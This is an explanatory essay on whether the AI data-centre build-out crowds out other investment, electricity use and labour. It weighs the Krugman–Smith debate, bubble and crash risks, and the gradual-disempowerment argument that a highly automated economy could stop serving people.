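# Could AI data centres and their energy supply crowd out human interests?

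## What crowding out means and how large the AI build-out is

Economists say that one use of a scarce resource crowds out others when its growth raises the resource's price or leads to rationing, so that the other uses shrink. Textbooks mostly apply the term to governments, whose borrowing can push up interest rates and discourage private investment. Economists now ask whether artificial intelligence could have a similar effect. The companies that train and run AI models are investing heavily in data centres, which are large buildings full of computer chips, and in the networks and power supply they need. This AI build-out uses money, electricity, equipment, skilled workers and land that households and other firms also want. People worry about more expensive loans, higher electricity bills and factories that never open in the present, and about a later economy in which machines do most of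 the work and people have little left to sell.

### How one use displaces another

When a new buyer enters a market where supply is tight, the price rises until sellers produce more or existing buyers buy less. The mix depends on the elasticity of supply (S), which is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the elasticity of demand (D), which is the percentage by which existing buyers cut back after the same price rise. If data centres suddenly want an amount equal to 10 per cent of a region's electricity, the price rises by roughly 10/(S + D) per cent, and a fraction D/(S + D) of what the data centres use comes from other people's consumption. With illustrative values of 0.1 for S and 0.3 for D, the price rises by about 25 per cent, and three quarters of the data centres' electricity comes from other people using less. If suppliers have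 a few years to build and S rises to 1, the price increase falls below 8 per cent and the share that comes from other users falls below a quarter.

Markets respond to wants in proportion to purchasing power, the income and wealth that a buyer can spend, so need does not determine who goes without. A pensioner who turns the heating down and a company that switches off a little-used server both appear in market statistics as "reduced demand".

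Financial crowding out works through interest rates. Savers supply only so much money at a given rate, so a firm that borrows heavily competes for it with a family that wants a mortgage and a manufacturer that wants a new plant. Lenders can then charge everyone more, and projects that were barely profitable at the old rate no longer go ahead. AI used to seem unlikely to have much of this effect, because the hyperscalers (the few firms that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) could pay for construction from their operating cash. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted that they would turn to debt, and they have. According to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, those four firms and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months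 of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations, the first shortfall since 2011. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, has named hyperscalers' borrowing as one reason for higher long-term interest rates, as Konrad Putzier and Justin Lahart reported in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. Paying out of profits would not remove the pressure entirely, because shareholders cannot invest elsewhere the money that firms keep for construction. The five firms cut their share buybacks by 83 per cent over the same nine months.

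Physical crowding out happens when two users want the same grid connection, memory chip, electrician or plot of land, and supply cannot grow fast enough for both. It can happen without any change in interest rates. Price may have little effect on who gets served, since a utility with no spare capacity can simply tell the next applicant to wait. The article in Mint describes a case in Mississippi, which was in the running for an aluminium smelter and an estimated 1,000 permanent jobs until a developer announced a data centre near one of the possible sites and tied up the electricity. The smelter went to Oklahoma. The account relies on one unnamed person who knew the operator's thinking, and because the smelter stayed in the United States, the loss to Mississippi is clearer than any loss to the country as a whole.

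Today's prices are poor evidence about long-run crowding out. If machines came to do most work, many people could lose the wages they spend, and businesses would then have little reason to serve them, however much the economy produced in total.

### When spending crowds in

The opposite of crowding out is crowding in, where one kind of spending raises other spending, usually because resources were idle and supply elasticity was therefore high. If electricians are out of work and power stations have spare capacity, a new data centre takes very little from anyone, and its builders spend their wages at other businesses.

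Electricity can behave this way. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, and a large, steady customer spreads that cost over more units of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, compares this to airlines, which can lower fares on a route that reliably fills. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, new demand can lower prices where a region has surplus power and raise them where supply is already tight.

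The same spending often brings business to one firm and makes it harder for another to hire. One electrician in the Mint article most recently earned $62 an hour on data-centre work, bought a large car with the money and is looking for a house. The carmaker gains a sale, but a housebuilder who needs an electrician now has to compete with that wage.

### What the largest firms spend

Most spending on the build-out goes through a handful of companies, so their accounts are the natural place to measure it. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power plants. They compared the total with US gross domestic product (GDP) and with private fixed investment, which is what American businesses and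 households spend on structures, equipment, software and housing.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms' capital expenditure | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| As a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

Spending was flat between 2022 and 2023, and all the growth came afterwards. The percentages are rougher than the dollar figures because, as Wachter and Wachter point out, the percentages are worldwide spending divided by American totals. A data centre that Amazon builds in Europe, for example, counts in the numerator but not the denominator. The spending figures also include Amazon's warehouses and other investment unrelated to AI, but they leave out Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

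The 2026 forecast has already gone up. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026), who follows these accounts on his blog, lists the guidance that four of the firms gave at the end of October: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, or $720–740 billion together. Oracle spent about $55.7 billion in its last financial year, which ended in May, and expects to spend $90–95 billion in the current one, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Depending on which Oracle year is added, the total for the five firms is between $775 billion and $835 billion, or about 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of GDP. The figure of $828 billion reported in the press covers a different five firms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, counted SpaceX,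 which now owns xAI, instead of Oracle and used the top of each range.

Many investors doubt that this pace will last. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. But the firms have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars.

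### What one data centre costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates the cost of a single campus for training AI models with a capacity of 200 megawatts, enough electricity for 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, or $11 million per megawatt. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. The chips and other computing equipment cost $5.6 billion, assuming that 70 per cent of the capacity powers graphics processors at $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, with 68 per cent going to computing equipment, 27 per cent to the building and 5 per cent to power infrastructure. Alphabet's accounts show a similar split. Fitzgerald reports that about 65 per cent of the company's technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres.

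These proportions matter for crowding out because the cheapest item is often the one that delays a project. Securing a power connection can take years, and an operator with billions of dollars of chips on order has good reason to pay more for a quicker one. It can also afford to pay more for electricity. At an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, a campus running around the clock would pay about $105 million a year for power, while its computing equipment, spread over six years, would cost over $900 million a year. If the price of power doubled, the operator's yearly costs would rise by less than a tenth, but an aluminium smelter's would rise by much more because electricity is a larger share of its costs.

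### Why the projections differ

Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts (200,000 megawatts) of data-centre capacity in the United States by 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that a thousand campuses at $8.2 billion each would cost $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8 per cent of GDP a year. He has since raised the projection to $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the new estimates, and the Mint article reported them. The article also cites a much lower figure from the bank Goldman Sachs, which expects AI investment in the United States to reach 1.9 per cent of GDP in 2026.

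Goldman Sachs's and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures differ partly because the first covers one early year and the second averages eight years, most of them still to come. Much of the smaller gap between Goldman Sachs's 1.9 per cent and Wachter and Wachter's 2.4 per cent probably arises because the latter includes spending abroad. Goldman Sachs's lower figure is the better guide to the pressure on American workers, grids and savings in 2026.

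Companies may not build all the projects they have announced. In the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), data centres of all types worldwide now have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, and another 120 could follow by 2030. That increase is well short of 200 gigawatts in one country by 2032. The outlook's investment figure is also lower, at a further $4 trillion worldwide by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That figure may be too low, since analysts' estimates in the Mint article put spending by five hyperscalers alone at $4.2 trillion in the four years to 2029.

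Costs are uncertain even for a fixed number of buildings. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026), both at Goldman Sachs, worked backwards from sales forecasts for Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to estimate spending of $765 billion in 2026 and $7.6 trillion over 2026–2031. They present this as a scenario for testing assumptions. The total depends most on how long a chip stays worth running. Replacing chips every four years instead of six adds hundreds of billions of dollars. The newest designs also cost $15–20 million per megawatt to build, compared with $11 million for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. In Lee and Greenbaum's base case, shortages of power and equipment delay the spending but don't reduce it much.

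### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA. That was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Earlier in 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. Its November outlook projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, with AI-optimised facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported. That projection would be higher without shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment.

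Data centres can affect the people who live near them much more than this small world share suggests. Nearly 80 per cent of capacity is in China, the European Union and the United States. According to Portfolio, the data centres planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more than the peak load that the grid there can now carry. Much of this planned capacity will never be built. Data centres also use much less power than their nominal capacity. Their 485 terawatt-hours a year averages 55 gigawatts, less than half of the 120 gigawatts that now exist. Operators fill their halls gradually and often ask for bigger connections than they need at first, so utilities have to guess how much to build.

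### Comparison with earlier booms

By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, American railway investment averaged about 2.4 per cent of GDP between 1865 and 1890. Electrification averaged 1.1 per cent from 1905 to 1925, the interstate highways 1.6 per cent from 1956 to 1973, and telecoms and fibre 0.8 per cent from 1996 to 2003. His projections for AI, at 2.8 and then 3.6 per cent, exceed all of these averages. A Columbia Business School summary also places AI above the railway boom at its peak, but the paper doesn't support that claim because it gives no figure for the peak.

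Wachter and Wachter estimate that the telecoms boom peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP, nearly twice Van Nieuwerburgh's average for it. Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.9 per cent for 2026 is above that peak but below the railways' average over 25 years.

A railway line built in 1870 could also carry trains for decades with repairs, whereas about two thirds of the money spent on an AI campus buys equipment that Alphabet, for one, expects to use for six years. Replacing a campus's $5.6 billion of equipment every six years costs over $900 million a year. If companies did build 200 gigawatts, replacing the computing equipment at that rate would cost more than $900 billion a year at today's prices, not counting any new capacity.

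## Two views of the present boom: a squeeze on everyone else, or a gain

In October 2026 Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, argued that spending on AI data centres was crowding out investment in everything else. The same month Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, argued that ordinary Americans were already gaining from the boom. Smith was answering an earlier post in which Krugman had written that companies had never spent so much to create so few jobs. They disagree mainly about whether the economy had spare workers and savings, and about how much of the benefit reaches people who own no technology shares.

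### Why the boom could raise everyone's interest rates

Krugman applies the textbook account of how government borrowing crowds out private investment to borrowing by private firms. He stresses that the account holds only near full employment, when households and firms already borrow all that savers will lend at the current interest rate. In a slump, government spending raises private investment, which is why he thinks the austerity after 2008 did so much damage. He believes unemployment is now low enough, and inflation high enough, for a surge in private borrowing to crowd out other investment.

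The same point follows from national accounting, in which a country's investment equals its private saving, minus government borrowing, plus the net inflow of money from abroad. If AI investment rises by 1 per cent of GDP and none of those three changes, other investment has to fall by the same amount. In the 1990s technology boom the inflow from abroad grew, and Krugman gives this as the main reason other investment rose at the same time. He finds no such surge in the balance-of-payments data today. Private saving could still fill part of the gap, because profits that companies keep count as saving and some households may spend less if interest rates rise.

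The rate on a standard 30-year mortgage rose from about 6 per cent before the Iran war to almost 7.3 per cent by early October 2026. According to Krugman, in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*, the rise adds $431 a month to a new homeowner's payments on a $500,000 loan, or $155,000 over its life.

It is harder to say how much of that increase comes from AI. In August, Krugman blamed both AI borrowing and the federal deficit in *What Are Bond Markets Telling Us?*. He ruled out fear of a government default or runaway inflation, because the price of insurance against default and investors' long-term inflation forecasts had barely moved. By October he thought AI was probably the largest cause, with the war as a trigger and indebted investors selling bonds. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, has a simpler explanation, which is that American incomes and spending are growing by about 7 per cent a year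 in dollar terms, so a yield of 5 per cent on long-term bonds is not high. AI investment is part of that growth, so the two explanations overlap. But if The Overshoot is right, rates would have risen somewhat without any data centres, and Krugman's evidence against a default scare can't be used to work out by how much.

### Why AI companies barely react

Higher interest rates discourage buyers of long-lived assets, such as houses, more than buyers of assets that lose value quickly, such as chips. The yearly cost of holding an asset, called the user cost of capital, is roughly the interest rate plus the rate at which the asset loses value. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent. A chip that loses 20 per cent of its value a year then has a yearly cost of 25 per cent of its price, and a house that loses 2 per cent has a yearly cost of 7 per cent. If the interest rate rises to 6 per cent, the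 chip's yearly cost increases by 4 per cent and the house's by 14 per cent. The interest rate would have to rise by more than three and a half points to increase the chip's cost by 14 per cent.

Data centres also include buildings, but that changes the result only a little. If computing equipment makes up 68 per cent of the cost of a campus, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, and everything else loses value as slowly as a house, a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate raises the yearly cost of the whole campus by about 5 per cent.

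In late 2025 Krugman argued in *Warning* that interest-rate cuts by the Federal Reserve (the Fed) could not rescue technology shares, because digital equipment has a short life. He added that economists have always struggled to find any effect of interest rates on business investment. That remark makes his later claim about "everything else" look too broad. A machine tool that loses 12 per cent of its value a year costs 17 per cent of its value a year to hold at a 5 per cent interest rate. A one-point rise in the rate increases that cost by about 6 per cent, which is much closer to the figure for the chip than to that for the house. If the boom does its damage mainly through higher rates, the damage should show up mostly in housing and commercial buildings. Where other firms have cut back on equipment, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as tariffs or the shortage of memory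 chips that Krugman says is hurting carmakers and computer makers.

AI companies have another reason to ignore borrowing costs. An August 2025 article from The Economist, republished by the Hindustan Times as *How America's AI boom is squeezing the rest of the economy*, describes the build-out as a race in which the winner may take the whole market. A firm that expects either to win a market worth trillions or to lose everything will not stop building because its loan rate rises by a percentage point. Housebuilders have no such prize, and the AI companies' persistence makes the squeeze on them worse. If the Fed wants total spending to fall by $100 billion and AI companies refuse to cut theirs, everyone else has to cut the full amount, and rates have to rise further to make that happen.

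The Wall Street Journal's chief economics commentator thinks this immunity is an illusion. In an October 2026 column republished as Mint's *Yes, the Fed can kill the AI boom*, he argues that higher rates affect the whole chain of finance. Investors who borrow to buy risky assets find their funding squeezed, and demand for new share issues, high-yield bonds and private credit dries up. His examples are the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and the dot-com and housing busts. The user-cost calculation shows whether a project is worth building at a given interest rate, but it assumes that someone will lend the money. That assumption was safe while hyperscalers paid for construction with their own cash, which they no longer do. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* suggested in July that AI spending might become less immune.

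The column is compatible with Krugman's point about the Fed, because a lack of credit can end a boom even if cheap credit cannot save one. It also suggests a limit to the squeeze, since at some interest rate AI companies would have to cut back too, though probably all at once and in a panic.

### Can investors be trusted to choose well?

Krugman expects the objection that private firms know what they are doing, so if they move money from houses to chips, the chips must be worth more. He first answers that taxpayers are subsidising the choice, especially since the tax changes in Donald Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill. One such tax break is accelerated depreciation, which lets a firm deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profits faster than the equipment wears out. At a 21 per cent tax rate, a firm that spends $100 on chips saves $21 in tax whether it deducts the cost immediately or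 over five years. But at 5 per cent interest, the savings spread over five years are worth only about $18 today, so an immediate deduction is worth almost $3 more. That offsets more than half of the extra yearly cost of a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates.

Krugman's other answer is that companies make expensive mistakes. Meta spent $80 billion on the "metaverse", a virtual world it later largely abandoned. He points out that Congress would hold endless hearings if a government programme failed on this scale, but the waste is just as real when a private company is responsible. The example counts against treating a firm's willingness to pay as proof that the money is well spent. But one failure doesn't tell us much about data centres, since companies also make investments that turn out far better than anyone expected.

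### The case that ordinary people gain

Krugman's earlier post noted that non-residential construction spending was flat and that construction makes up only about a third of a data centre's cost. Smith replies that anyone interested in jobs should look at employment. Construction jobs have grown in number and as a share of the workforce since the AI boom began in late 2022, with the largest gains in the trades that data centres need. Construction wages have also grown faster than the national average in 2026. Smith cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the build-out will need another 500,000 construction and trades workers by 2030.

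The wage figures are weaker evidence than the job figures. Smith notes that about 13 per cent of construction workers are undocumented and that the government has been deporting them, and wages rise when there are fewer workers as well as when demand grows. The column in Mint mentions a Florida builder who said that pay for framers, who put up the wooden skeletons of houses, had roughly doubled to more than $40 an hour because of the immigration crackdown, which has little to do with data centres. Housebuilders also have to match what data centres pay electricians, so higher wages can support Krugman's argument as well as Smith's.

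The money can also reach residents through local taxes. Loudoun County in Virginia has attracted data centres for two decades, and Smith quotes a New York Times report that credits the data centres with the county's impressive schools and libraries and newly surfaced roads. He adds that a county can raise taxes after a data centre opens, when moving it would be expensive. A county can also ask for money in advance through a community benefit agreement, in which the developer promises to pay for things like roads, parks or cheaper electricity for neighbours.

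A county's bargaining power is limited, however. Companies that expect a later tax rise will ask for guarantees before they build, or go somewhere else. Each time the computing equipment wears out, the owner can also put the replacements in another county. Smith accepts that noise and strain on the grid can leave a place worse off overall.

Smith's broadest argument is that data-centre construction supported total demand in 2025, when Trump announced high tariffs, changed them repeatedly and deported many workers. Smith would normally expect so much uncertainty to make firms stop investing. Capital Economics, a research firm, puts the construction's contribution to American growth at about 0.3 percentage points in both 2025 and 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, puts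 it at 0.6 to 0.7 points. Some of the gap probably comes from the treatment of imported chips, which add to American investment but not to American production.

This argument works only if the workers and savings would otherwise have been idle, while Krugman's works only if they would have been used elsewhere. The Economist noted in August 2025 that housebuilding and non-AI business investment were falling. AI may have been squeezing them, or tariffs may have been depressing them while AI kept the total up. Interest rates help distinguish these explanations, because weak demand elsewhere should lower rates, while competition for money should raise them. The sharp rise in long-term rates in the autumn of 2026 therefore fits Krugman's account better, although the war and the federal deficit also contributed. Smith may well be right about 2025, when the tariff shock was new, and Krugman about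 late 2026.

Smith also says that Krugman overlooks what people gain from using AI. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would pay $50 gains $30 a month, none of which appears in GDP. Smith points out that Krugman predicted in 1998 that the Internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Dolfen and colleagues later found that consumers gained a lot from online shopping. This is a good reason to distrust early pessimism, but we can infer little from it about the size of the gain from AI.

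### When a higher price is a real loss

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between a transfer and a loss to society. Suppose a crew of electricians charges $5,000 for a week's work, until a new data centre pushes the price up to $7,000. A hospital that still hires the crew pays an extra $2,000, which goes to the electricians. The hospital is worse off, but society has lost nothing overall. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a side effect that works only through prices, and they usually don't count it as a reason to intervene.

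A housebuilder who values the crew's week at $6,000 would drop out at a price of $7,000, and the crew would go to the data centre, whose owner values the week at $9,000. Society would lose work worth $6,000 and get work worth $9,000, a gain of $3,000. A higher interest rate similarly moves income from borrowers to lenders and stops the projects worth least in money. On this reasoning, crowding out is how a market puts scarce resources to better use.

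The same distinction applies to the benefits on Smith's list. Someone else pays for an electrician's higher wage and for the tax revenue that funds Loudoun County's libraries. These transfers may well be desirable, but they don't make society richer. Society does become richer when someone who would otherwise be unemployed gets a job, or when users value a service at more than it costs to provide.

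The reassuring conclusion depends on prices reflecting what things cost and are worth, and a subsidy can distort prices. If tax breaks cover $4,000 of the $9,000 that the data centre's owner would pay for the crew, the crew's work there is worth only $5,000. Society gives up something worth $6,000 to get that work, and is $1,000 poorer.

Pollution has a similar effect when nobody charges for it. If a week's work on the data centre causes noise and dirty air that cost the neighbours $3,500, its net value falls to $5,500, again less than the house. Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, complains in Toyo Keizai's *スティグリッツ教授が説く2027年の課題* that big technology firms do not pay the full cost of the noise and environmental damage they cause.

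Electricity is more complicated, because public authorities often set the tariffs and spread a utility's costs over all its customers. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on equipment that only one data centre needs. If the data centre uses 30 per cent of the utility's electricity and customers share the bill in proportion to use, the data centre's owner pays $30 million and the other customers pay $70 million. The owner would ask for the connection even if it were worth only $40 million, and society would lose $60 million. How often this happens depends on local rules, and household bills also rise for other reasons. Stiglitz worries that the public would have to pay for power plants that utilities build for data centres that later fail.

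Even when every price is accurate, a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so that it means ten times as much to a family on $50,000 a year as to a shareholder on $500,000. A data centre can therefore outbid a housebuilder even when the house would do more good. Likewise, when a new homeowner pays another $431 a month and a wealthy bondholder receives it, the total amount of money is unchanged but people are on average worse off. The winners from an efficient boom gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but markets do not require them to pay compensation. This is why Smith and Jared Bernstein, who chaired Joe Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, emphasise taxes and benefit agreements.

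All of these sums also rely on the $9,000, which is only a forecast of what the data centre will earn. If investors are caught up in a mania, that forecast may be far too high.

### Is it a bubble?

Krugman (2026), in *Lunch Money with Paul Krugman and Heather Cox Richardson*, defines a bubble as investment that has no realistic chance of paying off commercially and that people make because everyone else is. He says the test is commercial, not social. An investment can therefore ruin its owners and still be useful to everyone else.

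He discussed the question with Bernstein and Furman on 12 November, in *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026). Bernstein thinks AI is probably a bubble. The industry has spent over $1 trillion since 2024 and plans to spend about $6 trillion through 2030, while its revenue is a little under $300 billion. Bernstein estimates that it would need revenue of $2–3 trillion to justify the spending. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. If $6 trillion of assets wore out in six years, replacing them would cost $1 trillion a year, and a 10 per cent return would take another $600 billion, before anyone paid for electricity or staff. Buildings last longer than six years, so the replacement cost would be lower, but revenue would still have to grow several times over.

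Furman sees arguments on both sides. Customers can switch easily between chatbots, and an older model is good enough for most purposes, so AI companies may never have the hold over their users that Google has over its search users. But he called Tesla a bubble in 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000 per cent. He also thinks a small chance of an enormous payoff could justify today's prices. If an investor has a 90 per cent chance of losing everything and a 10 per cent chance of getting back fifteen times the stake, the average result is a gain of 50 per cent. Bernstein could therefore be right in most possible futures and still be wrong to advise against investing.

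But a good bet for investors may be a bad one for everyone else. Furman's example of an enormous payoff is Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, "taking over everything in the world". Krugman, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, notes that very high share prices could be justified by either much faster growth or a large shift of income from workers to owners of capital. Faster growth would make society richer, but a shift of income would not, and it would hurt most Americans. Krugman doubts that today's leading firms would capture the profits in either case, because cheap Chinese models that anyone can download already do most of what theirs can.

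Competition of that kind is bad for investors and good for users. Justin Wolfers says in Platypus Economics' *Anthropic's IPO, Tech Outages, and Are We In A Bubble* that AI could become very useful and very cheap while its makers earn little. Smith's claim about users could therefore hold even if a crash wiped out the hyperscalers' shareholders.

### What a crash would do

By late November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen 18 per cent from its recent peak, and the broader S&P 500 had fallen 12 per cent. Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, in *AI Bubble Update*, say that the bubble is deflating but that the economy is holding up so far. They count 29 market falls of 10 per cent or more since 1929 that came without a recession and 15 that came with one.

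Krugman (2026) is gloomier, writing in *After the Bubble Bursts* that the end of an AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession and that unemployment would stay high for years. He calculates that about $25 trillion of wealth would disappear if the value of American shares relative to GDP returned to its 2019 level. Households that feel poorer spend less, and this wealth effect worries all three economists more than the lost construction work. Furman estimates that about 75 per cent of data-centre investment is spent on imports, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, so most of the drop in orders would hit Taiwan and South Korea.

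The damage would depend heavily on how far share prices fell. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that a 20 per cent drop in the S&P 500 would take about one percentage point off growth, because share prices would go from adding half a point to subtracting half a point. He would expect a sharp slowdown, not a recession. Krugman's $25 trillion implies a much bigger drop, and debt could make either case worse. Bernstein worries that hidden borrowing, and deals in which AI companies finance one another's purchases, would spread the losses. In an earlier interview, KAXE's *Is the AI boom an AI bubble* (2025), he recalled that unemployment rose by a couple of points after the dot-com bust and by more than five after the housing bust, which shut down credit markets around the world.

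A crash would bring some relief to people squeezed by the boom. Interest rates and energy prices would probably fall, as The Economist predicted, and electricians and land would become available again. But a family that has lost its income can't use a cheaper mortgage, so housebuilding might not recover until the recession ended. A crash would also strengthen Krugman's case about waste, because the equipment would have turned out to be worth less than the houses and factories that went unbuilt to make way for it.

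A crash would remove much of the support for Smith's case. Construction jobs would disappear, counties that rely on data-centre taxes would have to cut their budgets, and the fall in spending would drag down an economy that the boom had protected from tariffs. The computing power would remain, and in December 2025 the economic historian Brad DeLong predicted that laboratories, factories and universities would be able to use it cheaply after a crash, as long as shareholders rather than lenders had paid for most of the build-out. That condition looks less secure now because hyperscalers have since borrowed heavily. The cheap computing would also be short-lived, since chips bought at the height of the boom would be out of date within a few years.

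A government could soften the recession by spending more, and this would be a case of crowding in because so many people would be out of work. Krugman expects no such help if the crash comes within two years, because he thinks the White House and Congress would fail to agree. Furman is less sure and can imagine Trump wanting to sign stimulus cheques. Furman's greatest fear is that companies might use a recession to replace workers with AI and never hire them back.

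## The view that the economy could stop serving people

Furman fears that lay-offs in a single recession could become permanent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend a similar worry to a time when machines do nearly every job better or more cheaply than people. They argue that the economy serves people today largely because it cannot run without them, and that this protection would weaken as machines took over the work. Total output might grow faster than ever while a shrinking share of it went to human needs.

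### Why markets serve people now

When someone buys a coffee, part of the price goes to a roaster, a shipping line and a farm in Brazil. These businesses supply the coffee because she has money, and they don't have to care about her to do it. She has money mainly because an employer needs her work. Workers receive more than half of American national income, and household spending makes up about two thirds of GDP, so firms compete largely for wages that other firms have paid.

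Kulveit and colleagues distinguish influence that people use deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, from influence they have simply because others need them. Companies, armies and governments have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative because they need them to do the work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it. Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's economy broadly produces what people want, but not that it is fair.

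Suppose a machine does the coffee drinker's job for less. She loses her wage, and much of what her employer saves goes to the owners of the machine and of the data centre that runs it. They spend some on themselves and invest the rest. If more machines offer the best return, money that used to buy coffee buys chips and power stations. Builders and banks shift towards those projects, so the economy becomes better at supplying machines and worse at supplying cafés. The next round of investment then favours machines even more.

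Only the start of this process is visible today. Firms have automated particular jobs for two centuries, but most displaced workers have found other work. Investment has also moved towards machines. The five firms that Wachter and Wachter studied expect to spend the equivalent of about 14 per cent of American private fixed investment in 2026, but they are building data centres in the hope of selling services to people, or to firms that sell to people. A lasting collapse in people's share of income and an economy that grows mainly by supplying machines are still predictions.

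### Four pressures to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures, including competition, that could keep this process going even if many managers disliked it. If an industry has a profit margin of 5 per cent, and keeping a person in charge of every purchase costs 2 per cent of sales, a firm that does so gives up two fifths of its profit. Rivals that don't can use that money to cut prices or expand. The same pressure applies to decisions as well as routine tasks, so managers could lose their jobs for the same reason as clerks.

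Machines are also easier to scale up. A health service that needs a hundred more radiologists has to wait about a decade while they train. Once a program can do the job, the health service can run a hundred copies as soon as it has the computers. Shortages of chips and electricity slow this down, but it is still faster than training doctors.

Gaps in regulation add to the pressure. Labour law and professional licensing rules are mostly written for work done by people, and legislatures may need years to rewrite rules that firms can outgrow in months. Taxes already favour machines in some ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that people pay high income taxes on their work. The American tax break on equipment that Krugman criticises also makes chips cheaper for firms.

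The remaining pressure is reduced investment in human skills, which could begin before machines can do the job. Suppose a course costs $100,000, including lost wages, and raises a graduate's pay by $10,000 a year for 40 years. At 5 per cent interest, the extra pay is worth about $172,000 today, so the course is a good investment. If the student expects AI to eliminate the pay advantage after ten years, the extra pay is worth only about $77,000, and she is better off without the course. Employers can make the same calculation about apprenticeships. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that investors would eventually stop funding things like universities, because full automation would pay better. Firms that cannot find trained people then have another reason to automate, so expecting AI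 to replace skilled workers makes that outcome more likely.

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which people hand decisions to AI because AI decides faster, lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and then cannot resist handing over more.

But higher wages can slow the decline in skills. If young people avoid a trade that still lacks workers, pay rises and attracts trainees again, much as data centres have raised electricians' pay. The loop becomes dangerous only if machines fill the gap before new trainees can.

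There is also little evidence that AI has started such a decline. The US National Center for Education Statistics found that the share of adults with the weakest reading skills rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. Most of that period came before the first popular chatbots, so fear of automation is an unlikely cause.

### Companies that no longer need customers

The idea predates the current boom. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its product lets a mother drive her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, raising profits each time. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the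 batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company is still efficient and growing, but it has almost no connection left to anything a person wants.

Alexander simplified the idea to two companies that could expand forever without a human customer. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment.

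He doubted that this would happen except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, later companies sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one. People should also remain the ultimate shareholders, however many funds stand between them and the robots. He did worry about a long chain of companies in which each wanted something slightly different from what its customer wanted. After a hundred links, the last company's aims might have little to do with human needs. But he expected superintelligent AI to arrive and disrupt everything before a whole economy could develop this way.

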